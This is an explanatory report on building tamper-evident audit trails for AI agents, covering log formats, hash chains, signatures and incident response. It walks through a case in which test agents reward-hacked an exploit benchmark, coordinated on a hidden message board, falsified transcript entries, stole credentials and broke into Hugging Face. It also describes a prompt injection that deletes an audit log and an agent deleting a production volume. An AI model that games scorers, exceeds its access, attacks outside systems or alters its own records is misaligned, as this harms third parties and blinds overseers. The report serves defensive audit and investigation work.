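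Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* proposes a format designed for audits. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that its author submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The current version dates from August 19, 2026 and expires on February 19, 2027 unless something replaces it. The "Standards Track" label at the top reflects the author's intention, and the IETF's page for the first version listed no IETF group responsible for it. A supplier that claims to follow this draft is therefore not following an IETF standard.

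The draft also omits some of what the sample record contains. It requires the agent's identity and version, the session, the type of action, the time and the outcome. The model's name and any human intervention are optional, so a log could meet the format without showing whether a person approved the migration. The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs, and allows only a hash of a tool's arguments. An investigator who already has the migration file can use the hash to confirm that it is the right one, but nobody can work out an unknown command from its hash. The team would have to keep the full text in a separate, restricted store.

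Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a different approach in another individual draft, dated September 7. The user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, and a shared identifier links them. In the shop's migration, the approval system, the harness and the database would each record their part. This deals better with handovers and shared accounts, because the database's record could contradict the agent's. But it requires every service involved to cooperate, and the draft describes an architecture with example records, not a finished format.

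Without waiting for these proposals, a team can adopt OpenTelemetry's names where they fit, add its own fields for rules and approvals, and convert the records later if a standard emerges. When buying a product, it can use the "Auditability Card" that Nian and colleagues propose, on which the supplier answers the five questions and explains what happens when logs are missing.

### Secrets and personal data

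A detailed log can itself become a security risk. In the rules-file experiment described earlier, one agent printed four API keys while listing its settings. A harness that saved every tool result would have copied those keys into the log, where more people might be able to read them. It would also copy any customer names and addresses returned by a database query.

Removing secrets, such as passwords and keys, before storing a log is safer than cleaning it later, because by then copies may exist in backups and monitoring systems. A filter can recognise many secrets by their format but will miss some, so the team should replace any key that turns up in a log.

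An audit trail that replaces sensitive values with hashes can still expose them. Someone can identify a hashed phone number by hashing every possible number until one matches, although Sharif's draft states that nobody can reverse its hash to recover the original data. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, which nobody can test this way without the secret key. They would keep any full text that investigators need in an encrypted or access-restricted store.

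Removing too much also makes the log less useful. If an agent sends customer records to the wrong address, an entry that reads "400 rows returned" doesn't show which customers to warn. The shop could store the 400 order numbers, without names or addresses, and look up the customers only if something goes wrong. Order numbers still relate to people, so they need a deletion date too. Sharif's draft replaces an erased record with a marker that gives the date and reason, so that an investigator can tell a lawful deletion from a missing entry.

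### Storage and speed

Basic records are small, averaging 524 bytes in tests by Shah and Kathrotia. At that size, a shop that runs 200 agent sessions a day with 100 records each would produce about 10 MB a day, or just under 4 GB a year. A large company that runs a million sessions a day with a thousand records each would produce about half a terabyte daily.

Full prompts, files and command output take up more space than basic records, and screenshots can add hundreds of megabytes to a single long session. A team can therefore keep the basic records for longer than the full text. Sharif's draft recommends keeping records for at least six months for ordinary systems and twelve for high-risk ones. The team might keep full text for only 30 days, except for sessions that changed a live system. For all other sessions, anyone investigating a problem after 30 days would find only hashes of the text.

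Speed is rarely a good reason to leave something out of an audit trail. Nian and colleagues report that checking and recording each tool call with Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The researchers were measuring their own tool, but even ten times that delay would be hard to notice. The bigger burden is probably connecting every harness, database and deployment system, and keeping the fields consistent when one of them changes.

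### Surveillance of developers

An audit trail of agents also records the people who use them. The sample record shows what Berg asked for, when, and that an earlier attempt failed. Over a year, such entries would reveal working hours, mistakes and questions that a developer might not want a manager to read. Since March 2026, GitHub has let organisations search agent sessions across their repositories, and Wang's article on Copilot presents this as a basis for overseeing agents. Because the agent's commits name the person who assigned each task, a manager could easily use the same data to rank developers.

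Developers who expect managers to read their prompts may write less candid ones, or use a personal account that the company doesn't log, which could make the audit trail worse. None of these sources measures how often that happens, but an investigator loses more when a session is missing from the log than when it is logged under a pseudonym.

Sharif's draft recommends using a pseudonym or role to identify anyone who intervenes. The team still needs to find out who approved a harmful change, so somebody has to keep a list that links pseudonyms to names. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national identity system for agents in which two public agencies each hold part of the link between an agent and its owner, so neither can identify the owner alone. A company could similarly allow the list to be opened only by a security lead and a staff representative together, and record each time they open it.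 In a team of four, though, colleagues will probably recognise the person behind a pseudonym from the work they were doing, such as changing discount codes.

Limits on how the records are used therefore matter more in a small team. The company can state in writing that it uses them for security and incident reviews, not for performance assessments, and restrict access to the people who do those reviews. It can also record less about work that stays in a sandbox and keep full details only for actions on shared or live systems.

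Recording how long a developer spends on each approval prompt would help distinguish considered decisions from reflexive ones. But it would also mean monitoring employees closely, and developers who knew about the timer could wait before approving. Team averages would show whether people are rushing without singling anyone out.

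## Protecting the record from alteration

An agent that can edit its own audit trail can alter the evidence of what it did, even without intending a cover-up. It might delete old logs while clearing disk space, or an attacker could plant text telling it to delete them. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. Hidden instructions make it send the database two commands at once, one that reads the users table and one that deletes a table called `audit_log`. If the agent's login allows both, the second command destroys the log entries that would explain what happened.

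### Records the agent does not control

Sharif's draft log format lets an agent write its own records only in deployments with little identity checking, and recommends that the first entry declare this. Elsewhere, the separate gateway or monitor that writes the records should sign them with its own key. Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to leave anything out. That may be true of the software, but the company running it might prefer that a customer never saw certain entries. The shop therefore also needs records from systems that neither the agent nor, ideally, the shop controls:

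| Source | What it can confirm about the migration | Who might alter it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's gateway | The request, the rule and the approval | The shop's administrators |
| The database's log | The login, the command and the time | The database's administrators |
| The cloud provider's log | Changes to storage, backups and permissions | The provider, or an administrator who can delete the shop's copy |
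| The code host | The commit and who approved it | The code host, or an administrator of the repository |

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a design for agents that run computing clusters, in which a gateway sits between the agents and all their tools. The gateway logs every call and decision with an identifier that investigators can use to match entries in different logs. For example, if the audit trail records that a migration ran on the test database, but the live database's log records a new column at the same moment, at least one of the two logs is wrong.

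Keeping several logs adds little protection if one login can delete them all. Logs stored in the same cloud account as the systems they describe can be lost with those systems, as PocketOS's backups were. A copy should go to a separate account, where the gateway can add entries but can't change or delete them.

### A hash chain of three records

With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the one before:

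h(*i*) = H(h(*i* − 1), r(*i*))

Here r(*i*) is record number *i*, H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The example below uses invented four-character hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes of 64 characters.

| *i* | Record r(*i*) | Previous hash | Stored hash h(*i*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05: Berg asks the agent to delete old test orders | 0000 | 5b20 |
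| 2 | 14:06: the agent deletes 400 rows from orders-live | 5b20 | c7e4 |
| 3 | 14:07: the agent reports that it has finished | c7e4 | 19af |

Suppose someone changes "orders-live" to "orders-test" in record 2. Anyone checking the chain combines 5b20 with the altered text and gets 8d31, which doesn't match the stored c7e4. The forger can replace c7e4 with 8d31, but the third hash then comes out as e602 instead of 19af.

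If the forger controls the whole log, replacing 19af as well takes a fraction of a second. The hashes 5b20, 8d31 and e602 form a valid chain, so someone who has only the log will find nothing wrong. Deleting records from the end is even easier, because records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without record 3. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a log with both a hash chain and signatures. The test detected changes to an entry's identity, model, time or tool, but missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

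Keeping recent hashes elsewhere solves both problems. If the shop had sent "three records, latest hash 19af" to an outside service at 14:08, neither the rewritten chain nor the shortened one would match. But this protects only what the shop has already sent, so a forger who acted at 14:07 could still succeed. Sharif's draft recommends storing a hash of each session in a separate system, but the recorder calculates it only when the session closes. In the test runs where Claude models broke into real systems, that could have taken more than a day. Sending the latest hash every minute leaves new records unprotected for much less time.

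Lawfully erasing a customer's data changes the record and breaks the chain. Sharif's draft replaces the deleted record with a marker containing the original's hash, so that a checker can accept the break. Anyone who can create these markers could also use one to remove an embarrassing entry, so someone should check that each marker matches a real erasure request.

### Signatures and who holds the key

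A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed a record. Someone who can rewrite the log can recalculate the hashes, but can't produce valid new signatures without the private key.

Aegis, the system that Yuan and colleagues built, signs records with a different private key for each agent. If an agent could read its own key, it could sign false records about itself, so the key should stay in the gateway or in hardware that signs without revealing it.

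An attacker who takes over the recording machine may get the key anyway. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed the goal of forward integrity, meaning that someone who breaks in now can't alter earlier entries without detection. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect those entries with little computation. The recorder regularly replaces its secret key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, from which it can work out all the later ones and check the log. An agent that took over the recorder at 15:00 would find only the current key, and it couldn't run the hash function backwards to get the key from 14:06. It could still write false entries from 15:00 onwards.

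As Nian and colleagues point out, a signature covers a log only from the time of signing. A team can't fix an unprotected log by signing it later, because someone may already have changed it.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Level | Protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No means of verification | Anyone with write access can change an entry unnoticed |
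| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | No cryptographic link exists between entries, so readers have to trust the storage |
| 2: hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the links after it | Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate it |
| 3: signed | Outsiders can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system | Someone with the key can forge entries |

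One survey rates Aegis at level 3, though two of its authors, Yuan and Zhao, also built the system. Only two of the approaches it covered had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Research on coding agents is also thin. Rashidi placed just one of the 39 papers he reviewed under provenance and auditability, and that paper's system looks for unusual actions instead of protecting the log.

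A higher level on the scale isn't always safer, because the scale ranks techniques regardless of who controls them. The signed log in the *ATI* test lost its last entries undetectably, which working append-only storage would have prevented. A signed log stored on a developer's laptop alongside its key may be weaker than an unsigned one in an account the agent can't reach. A team can combine the methods by keeping a signed chain in append-only storage under a separate login.

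### Finding one record among a million

Checking a single record in a hash chain can be slow. An auditor has to recalculate every hash from that record up to a later hash that is stored elsewhere, which may take hundreds of thousands of steps. The auditor also needs the contents of all those later records, including ones about other people.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. The recorder hashes each record, then hashes those results two at a time, and continues until only one hash remains, called the root. For four records with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

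root = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*))

To check the third record, an auditor calculates *c* from its text. The auditor then needs only *d* and the combined hash of *a* and *b* to calculate the root, without seeing the other records, and compare it with a copy stored elsewhere. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so proving that one record among a million is present takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

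In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed a version of the Merkle tree for logs that keep growing. In their benchmarks it handled more than 1,750 new events or 8,000 audits per second. They also stress that auditing matters, because a tree exposes tampering only if somebody requests proofs and compares the roots. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, notes that Certificate Transparency, a system for logging the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach describe.

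### What the Aegis tests measured

Before a tool call runs, Aegis extracts the text from the call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks and applies the team's own rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and adds the decision to a signed hash chain.

The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds mentioned earlier comes from 1,000 consecutive calls on a local setup. Yuan and colleagues say this includes extracting the text, contacting the gateway and checking the call, but they don't mention signing or storing the record. Those steps probably add little delay. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes another gate for tool calls, reports that adding an entry to its hash chain takes 0.73 microseconds. In *ATI*, all the checks on a request took about 174 microseconds, most of it spent verifying signatures.

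Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in its test set, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. The researchers chose the attacks from published techniques, and their detection patterns cover largely the same techniques. Even if future attacks came from the same mix, a perfect score on 48 cases would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. Real attackers can also keep changing an attack until it gets through, and the researchers accept that their rules may miss unfamiliar variants. A correctly written migration aimed at the wrong database might not match any pattern.

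Aegis wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries containing an "or" condition. If every call carried that risk, a session of 100 calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. An agent that mostly edits text would have fewer false alarms, and one that often queries databases would probably have more. A team can relax the check for a particular tool, but the check might then miss a real attack through that tool.

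### What each layer catches

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much each layer of protection contributes. They simulated a log of 10,000 agent actions and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two. They also tested a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the history and shows each to different people.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Same, with roots on a blockchain |
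|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain scored 90% because each of its records stores the hash of the one before it, so nothing checks the last record. The Merkle trees fixed this by giving each batch of 100 records its own root. A fork is harder to detect because each version of the record is valid by itself. Comparing the versions with a root published earlier exposes the second one.

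These percentages mostly confirm that the program implements the mathematics correctly. They aren't estimates of how often a real attacker would fail. The researchers acknowledge that detecting a shortened log after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

Full protection took little time and storage in these tests. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the recorder had to sign the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replayed five real sessions of the coding agent SWE-agent, though these contained only 38 events.

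The recorder also made the log easier to search, because of its named fields rather than its hashes. A text search of the plain log for one safety check returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search of the corresponding field returned only that one.

### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a public ledger with copies on many computers, designed so that no single company can quietly rewrite it. Agent Flight Recorder publishes each batch's 32-byte root on a blockchain and keeps the records elsewhere. Based on measurements from a test network and assumed prices, the researchers estimate that 100,000 records would cost $6,885 on Ethereum or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The shop's 20,000 records a day would cost about $1,377 a day on Ethereum or 46 cents on the cheaper network.

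A trusted third party can provide much of the same protection. A timestamping service, for example, receives a hash of the record and returns a signed statement of when it arrived, without seeing the record itself. A cloud provider can also protect its own logs. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in a customer's cloud account, links its log files with hashes, but anyone checking them has to trust Amazon. This works for a customer investigating its own agent but is less suitable in a dispute with Amazon.

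Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worth using when organisations that might end up in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two companies that already share an auditor may find a timestamping service or a public log cheaper and simpler.

Strangers in a dispute still have to establish which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. The operator also has to hand over the records and proofs, because a published hash can't restore a lost log. The researchers say only the blockchain version allows neutral checking among those they evaluated, but they didn't test signed digests or timestamping services. Two of the three researchers work at a research institute for cryptoeconomics, so they may be more inclined than most to favor blockchains.

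A timestamping service would probably have been enough for PocketOS. If PocketOS had sent it hashes of the session log while the agent worked, Railway could have checked that nobody edited the log afterwards. Using two unrelated services would have made forgery even harder, because both would have had to cooperate.

### An unaltered record can still be incomplete or false

Hashes and signatures can show that nobody changed a record after the recorder wrote it and secured its hash, but not that the recorder captured every action or that what it wrote was true.

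If someone keeps an action from reaching the recorder, the hash chain has no broken link to reveal it. Suppose the shop's agent runs a script that connects directly to the live database and deletes 400 orders. The gateway records the command that started the script but not the deletions, and every hash and signature is still valid. Aegis doesn't cover calls made outside the software it monitors, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder.

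A false statement can also pass every check. If the harness copies the agent's mistaken claim that it is working in staging, the chain will preserve that claim exactly, and the signature will show only which key signed the entry.

The shop can make gaps less likely by having the live database accept agent connections only through the gateway. It can also compare the database's log with the gateway's each day. If the database's log has twelve changes from the agent's login and the gateway's has eleven, one change bypassed the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest also running the gateway on hardware that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the operator hadn't replaced the gateway with a version that leaves some actions out of the log. They haven't built this yet, and they warn that a stolen hardware key would defeat it.

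## Using the record to detect and explain incidents

OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity by its agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The staff on call had the relevant records but misjudged them and let the test continue. A team therefore has to decide in advance who responds to an alert about an agent, who may stop the agent and what happens next.

### The steps of a response

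Suppose the online shop's daily comparison of logs finds a change to the live database that never went through the gateway. The shop could respond in seven steps:

1. Raise an alert that reaches someone on call, including at night and at weekends.
2. Stop the agent, along with any other agents it started.
3. Revoke its credentials, and any others it could have read or created.
4. Preserve the records by copying the logs, the agent's files and the damaged database before anyone repairs them.
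5. Rebuild the timeline from the session, gateway and database logs.
6. Find the cause, and check whether other sessions have the same problem.
7. Notify the people affected.

The first three steps should take minutes, while finding the cause can take weeks. Notification is last in this list but shouldn't wait for a full explanation. Restoring a backup over the damaged database can get the shop running again, but it destroys evidence of the damage. Restoring to a new database avoids this, and the team can practise it in a restore drill.

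### Warnings before the break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through a known flaw, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists its own alerts, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the other side. Together they give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
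|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | None that OpenAI reports |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged network scanning | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials; security tests resumed on July 7 |
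| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
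| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, more than six weeks after OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the misbehavior as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says only that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

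The June alert was accurate, and responders found the message board. They probably dismissed the alert because scanning a network looks normal during a security test. In early July, incident response leaders still didn't know how much the agents were communicating, although colleagues had seen the message board in May. Better logging would not have fixed either problem. Responders to an alert from a security test need a specific question to answer, such as "Is this agent attacking only its assigned target?", and earlier sightings need to be in one place where the next responder will find them.

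The June 27, July 5 and July 19 alerts all came on weekends. The attack on Hugging Face also began on a weekend. According to Dubach, it started in the company's production systems on July 11 and ended when Hugging Face cut access on July 13. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI now also expects teams that receive an urgent alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Its new monitors read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is hard to test, since OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for. The June alert did reach people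 in time, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the extra alerts.

If most alerts are false, pausing by default will interrupt a lot of legitimate work, and the team may start dismissing alerts as quickly as developers approve permission prompts. The shop could apply the rule only to agents that can reach live systems, where a wrong decision does the most harm.

### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

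On July 19, the alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine running their container and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The means of stopping an agent should therefore run under an account that the agent can't reach, and responders should test it before they need it.

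Finding every running copy was also difficult. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models that led the attack, but they then found another copy, which they shut down on July 29. OpenAI is building a tool that can stop work across the company by type of task or agent. A small team could start with a list of its active agents that shows where each one runs and who can stop it.

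Revoking an agent's login isn't enough if the agent can create others. During the July break-in, agents left signing keys and code for forging credentials in shared storage. On July 19, agents running a different model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and began rebuilding the affected cluster.

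If the shop's agent has read the settings file, the shop should replace every password in it, whether or not the log shows the agent using them. It should also list every login, key and scheduled job created since the session began. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched and then began replacing others as a precaution. Replacing passwords too broadly can break services that still use the old ones, so the shop needs a record of where each password is used.

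### Rebuilding the timeline

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, whose 1.2 million entries contained over 70,000 separate messages and files.

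From these records they established the scale of the incident, though every finding has some uncertainty attached:

| Finding | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | A few relevant agents may be missing from the transcripts |
| They sent over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13 | Agents also communicated in other places |
| About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face | Models did much of the sorting, and some agents may have joined only briefly |
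| Participation peaked on July 11 | The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them |
| About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries | The known cases were small tests, but subtler changes might escape notice |
| Many agents stopped at once early on July 12 | The researchers don't know why |

The researchers checked for gaps by sampling 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95% of the messages. Some transcripts had lost entries, often when a container reset, and the set contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

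The choice of records also affected the conclusions. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third, they received 1,196 that OpenAI had selected because the agent had used the message board, and they significantly expanded and revised their report. A search for known signs of an attack tends to miss agents that helped in other ways.

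OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained control of the servers that stored it. The researchers saw no agent succeed in deleting messages, but they can't rule out that one did. Copying the board at the first alert on July 19 might have removed some of this doubt.

The falsified entries are a more awkward problem. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the researchers received a different kind of log from the one OpenAI's graders and monitors see, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters because signing a transcript wouldn't expose a false command in it. Recording commands outside the environment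 the agent controls would make falsification harder.

OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions with the researchers and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's earlier warnings, its response or the attack on its own systems in July, so the account of the missed alerts comes from OpenAI alone. That account is easier to believe because it is unflattering, but outsiders haven't checked whether it is complete.

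### Using models to read the logs

People could not have read all this material in the time available. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and says that models let it finish the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

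GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the researchers believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would mostly have avoided. It left out a large amount of data from one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

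About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was helping investigate its own conduct. The researchers noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have noticed any. A team can reduce this risk by investigating with a different model, requiring it to cite a record number for every claim, and having a person read the records behind any conclusion that assigns blame.

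Safety filters hindered both investigations. Commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues got OpenAI to switch off the filters. Few companies could arrange that during an incident, so Hugging Face's advice to have a suitable model ready seems sound.

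### Finding the step that went wrong

A timeline may not reveal the decisive error, the step that would have prevented the failure if done correctly. Suppose the shop's agent reads an outdated page on Monday and saves a note that orders-live is a test database. On Thursday, another session reads the note and deletes 400 orders. The deletion is easy to find, but if someone corrects only Thursday's session, the note will still be there for Friday's session to read.

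Early methods for finding such errors automatically performed poorly. On Who&When, a collection of logs from failed multi-agent runs, the best of the first three methods identified the right step in only 14.2% of cases. Shah and Kathrotia report that a later method, DeFA, was the most accurate of those compared on the same collection. DeFA works backwards from the failure through the events on which each step depended. On TRAIL, another collection, even models that could take in very long texts were poor at locating errors that people had marked.

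Even a careful judge finds it hard to identify the decisive step. Shah and Kathrotia describe research on code changes that passed their tests but contained a security flaw. The mistake rarely began at the edit that introduced the flaw. Judges agreed more about the kind of mistake than about exactly where it started, and agreed least when the record kept only the final file.

Better records may help more than a better method of searching them. In the simulated runs described earlier, Shah and Kathrotia also tested whether a program could find the exact step at which they had planted a fault:

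| What the record contained | Planted faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style records | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| The researchers' full records | 98.3% |
| Full records without the source of each piece of text | 48.3% |
| Full records without approvals and links to saved states | 65.0% |
| Full records without what changed in each summary | 83.3% |

The 98.3% isn't comparable to the 14.2% from Who&When, whose failures weren't chosen to suit a particular record format. The lower rows are more informative. Accuracy fell most when the record omitted where each piece of text came from. In the shop's case, an investigator could use that information to trace Thursday's deletion to Monday's note and then to the outdated page.

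### One incident, several causes

No single step explains the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, though it doesn't explain why they were willing to attack another company to cheat.

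For that, OpenAI looked at the training records. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its tools could not do this. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. METR proposes that outsiders examine such questions too. The Decoder reports that its proposed full investigations would include tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and asking whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

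The two reports published on August 26 also disagree about the agents' goal. OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, since many were already sure that their tasks had no proper solution. The agents may have had both goals, since some did ask for published test material on July 8. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer, while removing the impossible tasks would address both motives.

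### What an agent's own explanation is worth

The PocketOS agent "confessed" to guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why it acted, partly because the question it was answering implied it had done wrong. A model also can't reliably look back at the computation that led to an action. It can produce a plausible explanation from the text of the session, as an outsider could, and the explanation would read the same whether or not it was true.

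Parts of such an explanation can still be useful. If an agent says it never checked which environment a volume belonged to, investigators can check that against its tool calls, but no log entry can confirm that it "guessed". They should therefore separate claims about actions from claims about motives, and treat those about motives as suggestions to test.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because nobody has yet asked the model to explain itself. In the Hugging Face incident, agents worked out within hours how to produce the expected answer for any of their tasks, but they spent days looking for other ways to cheat. This would have been baffling without their reasoning, which shows they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's scorer did no such check, so the agents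 could have submitted the answers straight away.

In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents may not have considered their actions cheating. But in the same records, Wijk and colleagues later read reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. These agents joined the attack anyway because they thought it would help the group.

Written reasoning can still mislead. It may leave out what determined the action, and a model that expects someone to read it may write something more acceptable. The agents in this incident researched ways to falsify their commands but seemed uninterested in changing their recorded reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning. If so, the reasoning was informative partly because training hadn't taught the models to disguise it,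 and models trained differently could learn to do so.

A stronger test of a motive is to rerun the session from just before the mistake with one thing changed. If PocketOS had the full session, it could replay it in a mock environment where the volume is clearly labelled "production". If the agent no longer deleted the volume, its claim to have misunderstood would be more believable. Because the same model can act differently each time, the investigator needs many runs of both the original and the changed session.

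### When part of the record is missing

A second record can sometimes fill a gap in the first. When a reset removed entries from an agent's transcript, any messages the agent had already sent were still on the message board. If the shop lost a session log, its separate database and cloud logs could also help fill the gap.

Nian and colleagues tested what investigators can recover when only the agents' text is left. Suppose four agents write a report together, and someone pastes it into a support ticket without the names. The method they used gives each agent's word choices a faint statistical pattern tied to a secret key. Someone with the key can use these patterns to work out which agent probably wrote each part of the report.

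With groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81.4% to 84.3%. It also recovered most of the order in which agents had contributed, scoring 0.912 to 0.949 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Results were much worse in a separate test in which the researchers removed every agent's identifier. Agent-level accuracy was between 21.51% and 24.45%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for other methods. A method that is wrong more than three-quarters of the time can suggest where to look next, but its results don't justify blaming an agent or the developer who ran it.

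The method works only if someone has built the patterns into the agents' output before the incident. It can't establish whether an agent broke a rule, and it can't restore an altered record. It would help little with the shop's missing orders, because investigators there need to know who ran a command and may have no text left to examine. Nian and colleagues present it as a last resort, not a replacement for logs.

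### Telling the people affected

Hugging Face published its disclosure three days after cutting off the agents, while it was still working out whether the attack had affected customer data. It told users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity, which they could do without knowing who was responsible. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI said publicly that its models were behind the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

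The two companies also solved the case by contacting each other. When OpenAI sent Hugging Face the credentials it had found on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also seen one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside storage account in its own logs. Neither company could have made the connection as quickly from its own records. A notice to another organisation should therefore go through a private channel and include details the recipient can search for, such as times, account names and server addresses.

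The delay was far longer in another case from that summer, which involved a Medicare portal. The access occurred on June 18, 2026, but was not discovered until August. The government received notice on September 10, 84 days after the access.

Depending on which day in August the incident was discovered, discovery took 44 to 74 days and notification took another 10 to 40. At least half of the delay therefore came before anyone knew there was something to report. Even a complete log does not shorten that interval if nobody reads it. A team that deletes the full text of its logs after 30 days would also have lost much of the evidence by the time of discovery.

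Automated checks can shorten the first part of the delay by comparing each agent's connections, daily or as they happen, with the list of systems its task needs. The second part depends on decisions a team can make in advance. The shop should keep a current contact for each customer group, supplier and authority it might have to notify, and name the person who can send a first notice while the investigation is still under way.

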